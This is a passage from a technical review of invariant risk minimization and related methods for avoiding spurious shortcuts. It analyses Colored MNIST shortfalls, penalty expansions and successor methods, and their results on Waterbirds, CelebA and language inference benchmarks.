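The paper also varied the training environments. With flip rates of 0.1 and 0.15, IRMv1 averaged 67.4%, only a point less than with 0.1 and 0.2. In Choe and colleagues' experiments, a difference of 0.05 between the flip rates was barely enough to beat guessing. The average flip rates differed, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but the newer one supports the suspicion that the earlier networks did poorly because of a training problem rather than a lack of information about colour. Adding a third environment, to give rates of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, resulted in 67.1%. The two-bit calculation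 had suggested that sampling error in a third environment could make guessing the best solution at such a large λ. This evidently did not happen with the real networks, perhaps because they can adjust their outputs image by image.

### Separating digit reading from colour use

The 19 test environments allow an estimate of how much of the shortfall comes from colour. The following figures are calculated from the published averages; the paper does not report them.

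As in the analysis of the 2019 results, a network's expected accuracy changes linearly with the colour flip rate β:

A(β) = (1 − β)·A_agree + β·A_disagree,

where A_agree and A_disagree are its accuracies on images whose colour agrees or disagrees with the label. The 19 flip rates are symmetric around 0.5, so the average accuracy over all of them equals the accuracy at β = 0.5, where colour carries no information about the label.

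Full-batch IRMv1 is still 6.3 points below the oracle there. Its accuracy changes by 3.43 points between β = 0.05 and β = 0.95, so A_agree and A_disagree differ by 3.43/0.9 = 3.8 points. Its accuracy therefore changes by only 0.4 × 3.8 = 1.5 points between β = 0.5 and the standard test environment at β = 0.9.

| IRMv1 training | Shortfall at β = 0.5 | Difference between A_agree and A_disagree | Further change at β = 0.9 |
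|---|---|---|---|
| Full batch | 6.3 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Batches of 1,024 | 5.1 | 2.3 | 0.9 |

The gap was published without a sign, so the change in accuracy from β = 0.5 to β = 0.9 could be a loss or a gain. If IRMv1's predictions slightly follow colour, its shortfall at 0.9 is 7.8 points, about 80% of which was already present at 0.5. If they go slightly against colour, the shortfall at 0.9 is 4.7 points. In either case, most of the loss seems to come from weaker digit recognition.

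The 2019 results give a similar answer, and there the direction is known. IRM scored 70.8% at an average β of 0.15 and 66.9% at 0.9. The straight line between them passes through 69.0% at 0.5, which is 4.0 points below the oracle's test accuracy. Colour accounts for the remaining 2.1 points of the 6.1-point shortfall. Comparing training accuracies, as the earlier split of this shortfall did, hides part of the digit-reading problem, because a little use of colour raises IRM's score in training. (This assumes that memorisation did not affect IRM's training accuracy.)

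In Lin and colleagues' experiments, a grayscale network trained on only 10,000 images scored 66.99%, close to the 67.13% average for full-batch IRMv1 trained on 50,000. IRMv1 therefore classified digits about as well as an ordinary network trained on a fifth as many images.

One plausible reason is that the network learns to recognise more digits through the risk term, which has little influence on each update when λ is very large. The warm-up before the penalty starts lasts only about 190 full-batch updates, and under ERM the network learns mostly colour in that time. The gain from small batches and more updates fits this explanation, but nobody has tested it directly on these networks.

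Colour could do more harm than the calculation suggests if the network followed it on some images and predicted against it on others, because the two effects would offset each other in the difference between A_agree and A_disagree. At β = 0.5, the network would be right only half the time on both groups of images. To explain the whole 6.3 points, it would have to follow colour on about 15% of images and oppose it on about 11%. That seems a lot for a network trained on the full dataset, but Lin and colleagues found that 20% to 40% of predictions changed with colour when training data were scarcer. Applying their colour-swapping test to full-batch IRMv1 at 50,000 images would settle the question.

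The same straight line explains why the rankings change with the test environment. With full-batch training, IRM Games ranked first at β = 0.9, followed by Fishr and IRMv1. Below β = 0.4, the order was reversed. IRM Games has the lowest average of the three, so it can lead at 0.9 only if its accuracy rises with β, which means it predicts against colour. This helps in the standard test environment and hurts in environments that resemble the training data. Smaller differences are less informative, because the paper gives Fishr's full-batch average as 67.05%, 67.49% and 67.88% in different places, a spread larger than many of the differences between methods.

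The accuracy gap grows when the penalty fails to stop the network from using colour. In Kamath and colleagues' failure case, with 10% label noise, IRMv1 averaged 76.9% accuracy with a gap of 27.7 points, eight times its gap on the standard benchmark. ERM averaged 83.1% with a gap of 13.8 points. The two-bit model predicted that IRMv1 would do worse than ERM in this case, but Kamath and colleagues' own networks had not shown this.

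### Why a finite penalty leaves some colour

*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) examines the smaller part of the shortfall, the remaining use of colour. It applies a method from Landau's theory of phase transitions, which physicists use to describe how a magnet loses its magnetisation as it warms up. The method expands the objective in powers of a quantity close to zero, here the network's use of a feature, and keeps only the first few terms.

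Their simplest model has one feature X and two weights, u in the first layer and v in the second, so the prediction is bX with b = uv. Write c for the average product of X and Y in an environment, and q for the average of X². The derivative inside the IRMv1 penalty is −cb + qb². Squaring it and averaging over environments, which a bar denotes, gives

λ·( c̄²·b² − 2·c̄q̄·b³ + q̄²·b⁴ ),

where each bar covers the whole product: the average of c², of cq and of q². Since b is a product of two weights, the three terms are of fourth, sixth and eighth order in the weights.

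The benefit of using the feature is roughly the average of c times b, which is only second order. When both weights are tiny, a second-order benefit outweighs a fourth-order cost, however large λ is. The penalty therefore cannot stop a network from starting to use colour. It only limits how far the use grows. In the model, the stable value near zero is about

b = (average of c − μ) / (average of q + 2λ × average of c²),

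where μ is the strength of weight decay. For colour in the standard benchmark, c is 0.8 in one environment and 0.6 in the other, and q is 1, so b is about (0.7 − μ)/(1 + λ). It shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero unless weight decay alone is strong enough to remove the feature. Some other invariance methods have a second-order penalty, which can eliminate a shortcut at a finite λ.

The expansion's leading term depends on the average of c², which measures how predictive a feature is, not how much it varies between environments. Near zero, the IRMv1 penalty therefore suppresses the digit as well as colour. The two cues differ only in how well the higher-order terms cancel the leading one. The following table shows this for the output sizes that ERM would choose for each cue alone.

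| Term in the penalty, before multiplying by λ | Colour, b = 0.7 | Digit, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth order | +0.2450 | +0.0625 |
| Sixth order | −0.4802 | −0.1250 |
| Eighth order | +0.2401 | +0.0625 |
| Total | 0.0049 | 0 |

The negative sixth-order term can make the best value of b drop sharply as λ increases. For a predictor that uses only colour, the objective has one local minimum near b = 0.69 and another near zero. The first is lower at small λ, but the second becomes lower at λ ≈ 50, and the best value of b drops from 0.69 to about 0.014. A search over λ designed for a gradual trade-off could easily miss such a change.

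With both cues available, the change can be gradual, because the penalty falls steadily along a path from ERM's solution to the digit predictor. At the 2019 setting, the weighted-sum model keeps a colour weight of about 0.001, which is probably too small to account for the 3.8-point difference between A_agree and A_disagree. The expansion explains why some colour use should remain, but trained networks seem to use colour more than the optimum of the objective requires.

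Wang and colleagues tested their predictions in simulations with one stable feature, one shortcut and four noise features, spread over four environments. Consistent with the higher-order terms, IRMv1's use of the shortcut did not decline steadily as λ increased. Small networks with one to three hidden layers broadly followed the predicted patterns, although behaviour at large λ varied between networks. In the simple two-weight model, IRMv1 took longest to recover from small disturbances at an intermediate λ, where the negative sixth-order term flattens the objective around the solution.

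They also ran an experiment on MNIST with the 2019 network and 25% label noise. The shortcut was a bright patch in the corner of the image instead of a colour. Its correlation with the label varied only between 0.66 and 0.74 across the four training environments and reversed at test time. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a negative one. A perfect digit reader would reach 0.75 with these noisy labels, but ERM scored about 0.22.

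In one version, all four environments contained the same digit images with the same flipped labels, so only the patch differed. Several methods then came close to the limit, and REx reached 0.735 while still recognising digits as well as ERM. In the other version, each environment had its own images, matched for digit and label. REx's best reported score was only 0.545, and all the methods tended to get worse at recognising digits as they suppressed the patch. The second version also had a quarter as many images per environment, so sample size may explain part of the difference. Still, the difference is what we would expect if the penalties react to chance differences in the digits themselves, which is another possible reason why IRM recognises digits poorly.

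IRMv1 lost digit information early in the first version, and in the second its digit recognition fell almost to chance at large λ. However, Wang and colleagues started every run with the penalty at full strength and no warm-up. A network whose outputs start near zero faces the barrier that the warm-up normally avoids, so the experiment is weak evidence about IRMv1 as people usually train it.

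## Replacement methods from 2020 to 2026 and how close they come to the ceiling

Bayesian IRM and small-batch training keep IRM's basic aim and gain one to three points on the full Colored MNIST dataset. Other researchers replaced the objective or gave the learner different information about which cue is spurious. Their papers use different datasets and selection rules, so each score is best compared with the ceiling from the same paper.

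### A game between environments

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* gives each of the m environments its own classifier wᵉ and predicts with their average, w̄. The environments take turns, and each one changes only its own classifier to lower its own risk:

minimise Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) over wᵉ, where w̄ = (w¹ + … + wᵐ)/m.

The method needs the same environment labels as IRM but has no penalty weight. In theory, training ends at a Nash equilibrium, where changing only one environment's classifier cannot lower that environment's risk.

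The paper proves that these equilibria are exactly the invariant predictors, provided that sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed. Suppose some classifier v did better than the average in environment e. That environment could then choose m·v minus the sum of the other environments' classifiers, which would make the average equal to v. No such v can exist at an equilibrium, so the average is optimal in every environment, as IRM's constraint requires.

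One version of the game learns Φ. In the other, the classifiers take the raw image as input, and a second theorem shows that this loses no invariant predictor as long as Φ is invertible. The theorem doesn't help on Colored MNIST, because no predictor based on the whole image is invariant there. A green 7 has the label 1 in 25% of cases in one training environment and 43% in the other, so the best output for it differs between the two.

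In practice, training oscillates. On Colored Fashion MNIST, which replaces the digits with pictures of clothing, the averaged classifier swung between a state that was 88% accurate in training and relied on colour, and one that was 75% accurate and almost ignored colour. The experimenters stopped training when accuracy fell below a threshold, which they set by looking at the accuracy plot and which required them to know that the less accurate state was better.

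This stopping rule seems to matter more than the equilibrium. Suppose each environment chooses a weighted sum of digit and colour under squared loss, with every weight between -1 and 1. The game on Colored MNIST then has an equilibrium, but the average weights are 0.30 on the digit and 0.51 on colour, so the prediction still follows colour.

The paper's Colored MNIST accuracies, in per cent, are means over ten runs with standard deviations.

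| Model | Training | Test | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game, raw image | 63.4 ± 1.1 | 59.9 ± 2.7 | 11.5 |
| Game, learned representation | 64.0 ± 1.0 | 49.1 ± 3.4 | 22.3 |
| IRM | 59.3 ± 4.4 | 62.8 ± 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Grayscale oracle | 71.8 ± 0.5 | 71.4 ± 0.7 | 0 |

The game's advantage is stability rather than accuracy, except on Colored Fashion MNIST, where it was also more accurate. The version with a learned representation scored 70.2 ± 1.5% there, compared with 55.3 ± 12.4% for IRM and 74.7% for the oracle. On a third dataset, of simple coloured shapes, IRM and both versions of the game scored about 50%, no better than guessing, while the oracle scored 67%.

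### Equal risks

Risk extrapolation (REx), which David Krueger and colleagues published in 2021, also uses environment labels. Its most common form, V-REx, penalises the variance of the risk across environments:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(f) + λ·Var(Rᵉ(f)).

The colour predictor from the squared-loss calculations, with outputs of ±0.7, has a risk of 0.185 in one training environment and 0.325 in the other. The digit predictor's risk is 0.375 in both. The variance penalty therefore makes the digit predictor better once λ exceeds about 49.

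In the two-bit model, this penalty avoids two of IRMv1's problems. For a predictor aX₁ + bX₂, where X₁ is the digit and X₂ the colour, the difference in risk between environments is proportional to b(1 − ka), where k is the average product of digit and label. When b = 0, the difference is zero for any a, so the outputs can grow from zero to the right size while the penalty stays at zero. The other solutions, with a = 1/k, never have lower risk than the digit predictor, so the counterexamples of Kamath and colleagues do not apply here.

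A drawback of REx is that it can favour a spurious variable over a causal one when the noise differs between environments. In the three-variable regression that motivated IRM, the causal rule Ŷ = X₁ has a mean squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The only linear rule with equal errors is Ŷ = X₂, which relies entirely on the spurious variable. With a large enough λ, REx would produce this rule.

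Requiring equal risk is also stricter than IRM's constraint when the mix of inputs shifts. The earlier rule that is right on 95% of sharp images and 60% of blurred ones has a higher risk in a training environment with more blurred images, so REx penalises it. IRM's constraint does not depend on how often each kind of image occurs. REx's penalty favours rules that work equally well on both kinds, but it could also count against a good rule when one environment contains harder images.

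Bai and colleagues tested V-REx on Colored MNIST using fixed features from CLIP. It scored 54.8 ± 3.5%, about 20 points below the 75% limit. Although V-REx behaves better than IRMv1 in the two-bit model, it scored five points lower in this test under the same selection rule.

### Equal outputs for each label

Huh and Baidya reverse IRM's condition. IRM requires the average label for a given output to be the same in every environment. Their method, called MRI for "mirror reflected IRM", requires the average output for a given label to be the same. The practical version, MRI-v1, minimises the average training risk subject to

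E[φY] being equal in all environments,

where φ is the model's output. With labels of ±1 that are equally common, E[φY] is half the difference between the average outputs for the two classes.

In the two-bit model, E[φY] = ka + ρb, where ρ is the average product of colour and label. Only ρ changes between environments, so MRI-v1's constraint holds exactly when b = 0. Like V-REx, MRI-v1 leaves the digit weight free, so it has neither a barrier near zero nor extra solutions that use colour. Huh and Baidya prove that in linear problems with s spurious features, more than s environments are enough to remove them all if the environments differ in enough directions.

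The method assumes that label proportions and the distribution of the invariant features are the same in every environment. Colored MNIST meets this assumption, but the three-variable regression does not. In the regression, E[φY] = σ²(a + 2b), so the constraint requires a = −2b. Every rule that satisfies this is uncorrelated with Y, so the best one is the constant zero.

### How a different optimiser prevents the collapse

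Huh and Baidya prevented IRMv1's collapse to the null predictor's log-loss of 0.69 without changing its constraint. They used the augmented Lagrangian method, which minimises

R + μ·Σₑ cₑ² + Σₑ νₑ·cₑ,

where R is the average risk and cₑ is the derivative that IRMv1 wants to be zero in environment e. The multipliers νₑ accumulate past violations. If cₑ stays positive, νₑ keeps rising and pushes it down harder.

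The usual penalty method has only the first two terms, so it needs a huge μ to bring cₑ close to zero. On Colored MNIST, the penalty runs used μ = 10,000, while the augmented Lagrangian runs used μ = 1. With squared loss and an averaged risk, the barrier that keeps small outputs near zero appears once μ exceeds 8. At μ = 1, the outputs can probably reach a useful size while the multipliers are still building up, which would act as a built-in warm-up.

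The table shows the results on standard Colored MNIST. The oracle is again ERM trained on images whose colour is uncorrelated with the label.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85% | 10% | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| IRMv1, penalty | 73% | 23% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 64% | 66% | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| MRI-v1, penalty | 68% | 63% | 0.62 | 0.66 |
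| MRI-v1, augmented Lagrangian | 66% | 65% | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Oracle | 74% | 74% | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Changing the optimiser raised IRMv1's test accuracy by 43 points, but its test loss is still 0.69. This time the network's predictions were informative, but it was overconfident in some of its mistakes. A model that is right 66% of the time and always assigns its predictions a probability of 66% would have a loss of 0.64.

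MRI-v1 comes close to that standard, with 65% accuracy and a loss of 0.64. Its accuracy is no higher than IRMv1's under the augmented Lagrangian, and both are eight or nine points below the oracle. With the ordinary penalty, MRI-v1's accuracy is 40 points higher than IRMv1's. The new objective therefore mostly makes training easier, and a better optimiser improves accuracy nearly as much.

MRI-v1's advantage in loss is larger on the low-noise version of Colored MNIST, where the IRMv1 constraint has extra solutions that use colour. MRI-v1 had a test loss of 0.29 there, compared with 0.47 for IRMv1 and 0.24 for the oracle, although its accuracy was one percentage point lower than IRMv1's. Over a wide range of hyperparameters on this version, MRI-v1 stayed fairly close to the oracle, while IRMv1 often fell to chance or did much worse at test than in training.

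### Total variation

Total variation measures how much a function changes over its domain. Engineers use it to remove noise from images while keeping sharp edges. Lai and Wang argued in 2024 that the IRMv1 penalty is a squared form of total variation, and proposed a form based on absolute values. Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, also let the penalty weight change during training. Their objective is

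min over Φ, max over Ψ of: average risk + λ(Ψ, Φ)·(average of |dRᵉ/dw|)².

A second network, with parameters Ψ, takes the first network's parameters as input and outputs the weight λ. Training adjusts the first network to lower the objective and the second to raise the penalty.

The absolute values make little difference on the standard benchmark. For the colour predictor, the derivative is −0.07 in one environment and +0.07 in the other, so the average of the squares and the square of the average absolute value are both 0.0049. The two penalties are zero for the same predictors, so the predictors that pass IRMv1 and still use colour would pass this test too.

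The adversarial weight is close to an automatic schedule for raising λ, because the second network can increase the objective by raising λ whenever the penalty is above zero. Wang, Lai and Zhong prove that their algorithm converges, but the proof uses steps that shrink so fast that their total length is finite. Any such sequence converges, whether or not it ends at a good predictor.

Their Colored MNIST is a different task, with ten digit classes on red, green or blue backgrounds. Without environment labels, a further network inferred the environments from each image's average red, green and blue values. This choice of input comes close to specifying colour as the feature to check.

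| Penalty | Fixed λ | Learned λ |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | 95.0 ± 1.5% | 96.7 ± 0.6% |
| Absolute value | 93.2 ± 3.6% | 95.1 ± 2.4% |

The learned weight adds almost two points in both rows, but with ten runs the gain in the second row could be due to chance. The absolute-value penalty, which the theory favours, did slightly worse than the squared one. These accuracies are too high for the data to have the usual 25% label noise, so the 75% limit does not apply.

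### Treating the strongest cue as the shortcut

*Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) replaces environments with the assumption that the features most strongly correlated with the label are the shortcuts. Its method, SITAR, jointly trains an encoder that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, a decoder that reconstructs the image from them, and a classifier that predicts the label. A penalty on the encoder encourages each number to capture a separate factor, such as colour.

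SITAR then computes vⱼ, the absolute correlation between the j-th number and the label, and adds noise with standard deviation α·vⱼ to that number. The classifier is trained to predict the label from the noisy numbers while keeping its output close to what it would be without noise. Pal and colleagues show that, when the noise is small, this amounts to penalising the classifier for responding sharply to each number, in proportion to vⱼ².

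The assumption holds on standard Colored MNIST, where the label's average correlation is 0.7 with colour and 0.5 with the digit group. If each cue is represented by one number and we consider only the noisy prediction term, with squared loss and α = 3, the best weights are 0.14 on the digit and 0.12 on colour, so the prediction follows the digit. Both weights are small because the noise affects both cues.

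On the failure case of Kamath and colleagues, the same settings produce the opposite result. The digit's correlation with the label is 0.8 there and colour's is 0.55, so the digit gets more noise. The weights become 0.11 on the digit and 0.13 on colour, and the prediction follows colour, although ERM would have followed the digit. (A real encoder may spread the digit's shape over many numbers, each weakly correlated with the label, and that would protect it from the noise.)

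SITAR can therefore work when every training image has the matching colour, where IRM would have no difference between environments to detect. But it relies on the shortcut being the stronger cue, which cannot be confirmed from a single training distribution.

### The order of the data

Deceptive risk minimisation (DRM), from Majumdar, needs the examples in the order in which someone collected them. It looks for a representation in which the sequence seems to come from one unchanging distribution. For Colored MNIST, the penalty works in four steps:

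1. For each image, find the distance from its representation to the nearest other one with the same label.
2. Rank that distance among those of the same-label images seen so far. If nothing has changed over time, the ranks are evenly spread.
3. Let an imaginary gambler bet against an even spread. The gambler's capital tends to grow if the distribution changes.
4. Add the average capital, multiplied by λ, to the ordinary loss.

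Majumdar replaced the ranking with a smooth approximation so that a network could learn from the penalty. Training on Colored MNIST used 2,000 images, with two epochs of plain ERM and one epoch with λ = 5,000,000. The colour flip rate changed from 0.1 to 0.4 halfway through. DRM did about as well as IRM, which had the environment labels. The task had the usual 75% limit.

In this test, the order of the examples is almost as informative as the environment labels. The average product of colour and class label drops from 0.8 to 0.2 at the halfway point, so a simple check for changes would find the boundary between environments.

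A two-dimensional toy problem is more demanding because the flip rate of its spurious input rises gradually from 0 to 0.3. Majumdar considers IRM not directly applicable there, although splitting the sequence in half would give two environments with average flip rates of 0.075 and 0.225. DRM reportedly comes close to the 75% limit on this problem. In a separate sweep over λ, however, average test accuracy ranged from 56% to 72%, with 63% at the λ used in the main experiment. Choosing λ by training accuracy would have been a mistake, because the setting with the highest training accuracy, 74%, scored only 57% at test.

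Like MRI-v1, DRM can only remove kinds of variation that occur in the training data. If a table's colour varies only between shades of blue and green in training, a representation that still depends on red can look perfectly stable.

### Pairs of images that differ only in colour

GRIT, the method of Bai and colleagues, uses direct evidence about what to ignore. On Colored MNIST, this consists of 256 pairs, each showing the same training digit once in red and once in green. The method subtracts the two CLIP feature vectors in each pair to get a difference δ, and then finds the r directions in which these differences vary most, using the matrix

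(1/n)·Σ δδᵀ, summed over the n pairs.

GRIT removes those directions from every feature vector and trains a classifier on what is left. Because the removal comes before training the classifier, GRIT can be combined with ERM, IRMv1 or any other objective.

A simpler method uses the same pairs but penalises the classifier for giving different outputs to the two images in each pair. The penalty acts on every direction in which the pairs differ, including those that reflect noise. With 256 pairs, these directions could span up to 256 of the 512 feature dimensions, whereas GRIT removed at most 24. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

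| Objective | No pairs | Output penalty | GRIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.0 | 57.2 | 67.9 |
| V-REx | 54.8 | 60.0 | 68.2 |
| IRMv1 | 59.9 | 61.3 | 70.3 |
| Fishr | 65.3 | 65.3 | 68.9 |

These results allow the clearest comparison between a better objective and better information, because the features, labelled images and selection rule are the same throughout. IRMv1 beats ERM by 43 points without pairs, but by 2.4 with GRIT. The pairs alone raise ERM's score by 51 points, putting it above all eight objectives that Bai and colleagues tested without pairs. With GRIT, the eight scores lie between 67.6% and 70.3%.

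The objective still matters when the information is limited to environment labels. Six of the eight objectives use those labels, and without pairs their scores range from 30.9%, for a method that gives more weight to groups of images with high losses, to 65.3% for Fishr. None of the six does as well as ERM with 256 informative pairs.

Bai and colleagues also used extra information to select a model. They kept the one with the highest minimum accuracy on validation images coloured at flip rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The colour rule's minimum is 70% and a perfect digit reader's is 75%, so this selection method can favour the digit without any images from the reversed test environment. But the margin is narrow, because a model that ignores colour has to put more than 90% of digits in the right group to beat the colour rule, and even the best GRIT score corresponds to only about 91%.

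Anyone who can recolour a digit to make such pairs already knows that colour is irrelevant, and could instead convert every image to grayscale, as is done for the oracle. GRIT is more useful when people can recognise irrelevant variation but can't easily remove it, such as the differences between images of similar tissue from one patient taken with two microscopes.

Real pairs of this kind would be noisy. Bai and colleagues studied this with CueMNIST, which has two colour cues that both reverse at test time. They added noise to the pair differences and found that GRIT's error in locating the two colour directions fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs. The output penalty was competitive with GRIT when there were few pairs, but with 4,096 pairs GRIT reached 80.0% and the output penalty 71.4%. Even with many pairs, a cue that hardly varies within them remains hard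 to find.

### When colour should stay in the model

All these methods try to make the classifier ignore whatever changes between environments. Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, argue that this is the wrong aim when the environment affects the label directly. Their example is diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays. If hospitals use different diagnostic criteria, the same lungs can receive different labels, and in general no representation of the image has a stable relation to the diagnosis. An invariance constraint could then discard the signs of disease along with the hospital's imaging style.

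They propose modelling the environment's effect and then averaging over it. In the simplest version, a network computes a score from the image, and each environment adds its own constant γₑ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero:

E[Y | X, γₑ] = g(score(X) + γₑ),

where g turns the sum into a probability or another kind of prediction. Training estimates the network and the spread of γₑ together. For a new hospital, the model averages its prediction over the possible values of γₑ. With two classes and the usual logistic g, this averaging changes the stated confidence but never the predicted class. The benefit for accuracy has to come from training, where the constants can absorb differences between hospitals that the network would otherwise try to explain from the image. Slavutsky and Blei report that such models outperform invariant methods on a range of difficult tasks.

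Their goal is good average performance on new environments from the same population as the training ones, while IRM aims for good performance in the worst case. Using colour would improve average performance on Colored MNIST if new environments had flip rates similar to the training rates of 0.1 and 0.2. A model that used colour would then be about 85% accurate, and one that ignored it could not exceed 75%.

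A suitable model of Colored MNIST would give colour a different weight in each environment. An added constant would not capture the change between environments, because half the labels are 1 in every environment and the link between colour and the label is what varies. The best weights for colour alone, in log-odds, are 2.20 and 1.39 in training and −2.20 at test time. Two environments give only a rough idea of the spread, but the test value is about seven standard deviations below the training mean. A model fitted to the training environments would therefore rely on colour and fail much as ERM does. Discarding colour makes sense only for someone who already suspects that its link to the label could weaken drastically or reverse.

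## Backgrounds, faces and text: whether the Colored MNIST result carries over

With favourable tuning, IRM beats ERM by up to 50 points on coloured digits. It also wins by wide margins on other datasets where the experimenters built in the shortcut. On photographs and text that keep their original labels, it mostly gains little over ERM and sometimes does worse. Its shortfall is also harder to measure there, because backgrounds and turns of phrase are harder to remove than colour.

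### Built-in shortcuts and natural ones

*What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* compared ERM and IRMv1 on five datasets of photographs and drawings, using ResNet-18, a standard image network. Two of the datasets copy the design of Colored MNIST. One pairs pictures of objects with colours that predict the class. In the other, CIFAR-MNIST, the task is to tell birds from planes, and each picture comes with a handwritten 0 or 1, each of which usually appears with the same class.

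The other three datasets are closer to ordinary data. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell whether the person is smiling. The shortcut is hair colour, and the experimenters varied its link to smiling by choosing which images went into each environment. They added no shortcut to PACS, which consists of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, or to VLCS, which combines four photograph collections.

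The table gives average accuracy over the test environments in per cent, and the gap in points between the best and worst environments.

| Dataset | ERM, average | IRMv1, average | ERM, gap | IRMv1, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured objects | 41.1 | 64.4 | 86.4 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-MNIST | 40.4 | 61.5 | 85.5 | 7.2 |
| CelebA | 72.4 | 72.5 | 10.7 | 10.2 |
| PACS | 70.0 | 68.9 | 14.3 | 15.0 |
| VLCS | 63.2 | 62.7 | 12.4 | 12.7 |

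IRMv1 beats ERM by more than 20 points on the two constructed datasets and matches it on CelebA. It trails ERM slightly on PACS and VLCS, but by at least four standard errors, so the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already found in DomainBed that carefully tuned ERM could beat IRMv1 on these two datasets. The averages for PACS and VLCS include new images from the three training domains, so only a quarter of each score comes from an unfamiliar domain.

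The gaps may explain why the results differ. On the constructed datasets, ERM's accuracy collapses when the shortcut reverses. On CelebA, it varies by only 10.7 points across 19 environments with different correlations between hair colour and smiling. ERM must therefore have relied mostly on features other than hair colour, probably the mouth, so IRMv1 had little to correct. Yet IRMv1 barely reduced the remaining dependence on hair colour. For PACS and VLCS, the gap is weaker evidence about shortcuts, because some domains may be harder than others.

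The paper's own method, BLOC-IRM, trains a classifier for each environment, averages these classifiers and penalises the average in any environment where it is not optimal. It had the highest average accuracy on all five datasets, but its lead over ERM was only 1.0 point on CelebA and 0.4 on PACS and VLCS.

None of these five comparisons includes an equivalent of the grayscale oracle, but one exists for Colored Fashion MNIST. There, grayscale training averaged 74.1% and IRMv1 averaged 68.8% with small batches, a shortfall of 5.3 points, close to the 5.1 on digits. When the training environments also had uneven mixes of classes, objects or colours, the shortfall rose to between 7.7 and 8.9 points on clothing and between 5.4 and 6.2 on digits. Such uneven mixes may partly explain why IRM does worse on natural data.

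### Birds on land and water

Waterbirds is a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most training images show a bird on its usual background. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy over the four combinations of bird and background.

Two papers from 2026 reported opposite results for IRM. Bai and colleagues trained classifiers on fixed CLIP features, while Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, trained an entire ResNet-50. Both comparisons included GroupDRO, which gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss, so it requires a background label for every training image.

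| Source | Model selection | ERM, worst group | IRMv1, worst group | GroupDRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Validation data with group labels | 52.7% | 47.8% | 79.8% |
| Medina and colleagues | Mean of average and worst-group validation accuracy | 23.7 ± 21.1% | 84.4 ± 3.0% | 86.0 ± 1.2% |

The invariance penalty probably did not cause the 61-point lead in the second row, even though the lead resembles the Colored MNIST result. Medina and colleagues report that in both of the training environments they built, waterbirds make up 11.8% of the pictures with a land background and 38.7% of those with a water background. Only the share of land backgrounds differs, at 70% in one and 51% in the other. The background therefore has the same relation to the label in both environments, so IRM's constraint does not exclude it.

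Four other methods with quite different penalties scored between 84.7% and 85.6%. They and IRM drew equal numbers of images from each environment, whereas ERM drew images at random. Something in the shared set-up probably raised all five scores, although equal sampling alone would not change how well the background predicts the bird. ERM's standard deviation of 21 points over three runs suggests that some of its runs failed badly.

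Medina and colleagues' results on CelebA need the same caution. The label was hair colour and the shortcut was gender. IRM's worst-group accuracy was 82.0% and ERM's was 39.6%, but the other four methods scored between 80.6% and 82.4%. The environments did differ this time, with 20% of the women blonde in one and 27% in the other.

The fairer comparison is between IRM and the methods that shared its sampling. On the hard version of Spawrious, a set of AI-generated pictures of dog breeds against changing backgrounds, IRM's worst-group accuracy was 35.2%. The other four methods with that sampling scored between 48.2% and 55.4%, and ERM scored 54.9%.

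In Bai and colleagues' experiment, all the methods used the same features and images. IRMv1 scored five points below ERM on Waterbirds, although it had scored 43 points above ERM on coloured digits. V-REx and Fishr also scored below ERM. GroupDRO scored 79.8%, so the features contained enough information about the bird, and ERM's problem was how its classifier weighted them. Adding GRIT, with 240 pairs that showed the same bird on both backgrounds, raised ERM to 70.1% and IRMv1 to 78.8%.

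### Word patterns in language inference

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The standard datasets contain shortcuts: hypotheses with words such as "not" often contradict the premise, and premises that share many words with the hypothesis often imply it. In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't* (2021), Dranker, He and Belinkov moved from an artificial version of this task to a natural one in three steps.

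The first step used "sentences" of one or two letters, with label noise and an added letter that served as the shortcut. IRM was 75.4% accurate on the noisy training data and 100% accurate on a clean test set with the shortcut reversed, where ERM scored 0%.

For the second step, they added one of three artificial tokens to each hypothesis in SNLI, a large collection of real sentence pairs. The token matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. They trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on these data. They also trained it on the original sentences without tokens, as a direct equivalent of the grayscale oracle.

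| Model | Token right 80% of the time | Token right 33% of the time | Token always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.5% | 85.2% | 79.2% |
| IRM | 92.3% | 87.2% | 83.5% |
| Trained without tokens | 90.0% | 89.3% | 88.9% |

When the token was always wrong, IRM closed 44% of the gap between ERM and the oracle, compared with 89% in the 2019 experiment on Colored MNIST. This left it 5.4 points behind the oracle. With three classes, a token that is right a third of the time carries no information, and IRM was still 2.1 points behind the oracle in that case. The other 3.3 points came from following the token. On coloured digits, by contrast, most of the shortfall came from weaker digit recognition.

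ERM did much better here than on coloured digits because the sentences predicted the label better than the shortcut did. A model trained without the tokens was about 90% accurate, while the token predicted the label correctly 80% of the time in training.

The third step used shortcuts already present in the data. Dranker and colleagues trained a model on the shortcut alone, such as the hypothesis without its premise, and sorted the examples by whether its prediction was confidently right, confidently wrong or uncertain. They then mixed these groups into two environments so that the shortcut was right in 70% of the confident cases in one and 90% in the other.

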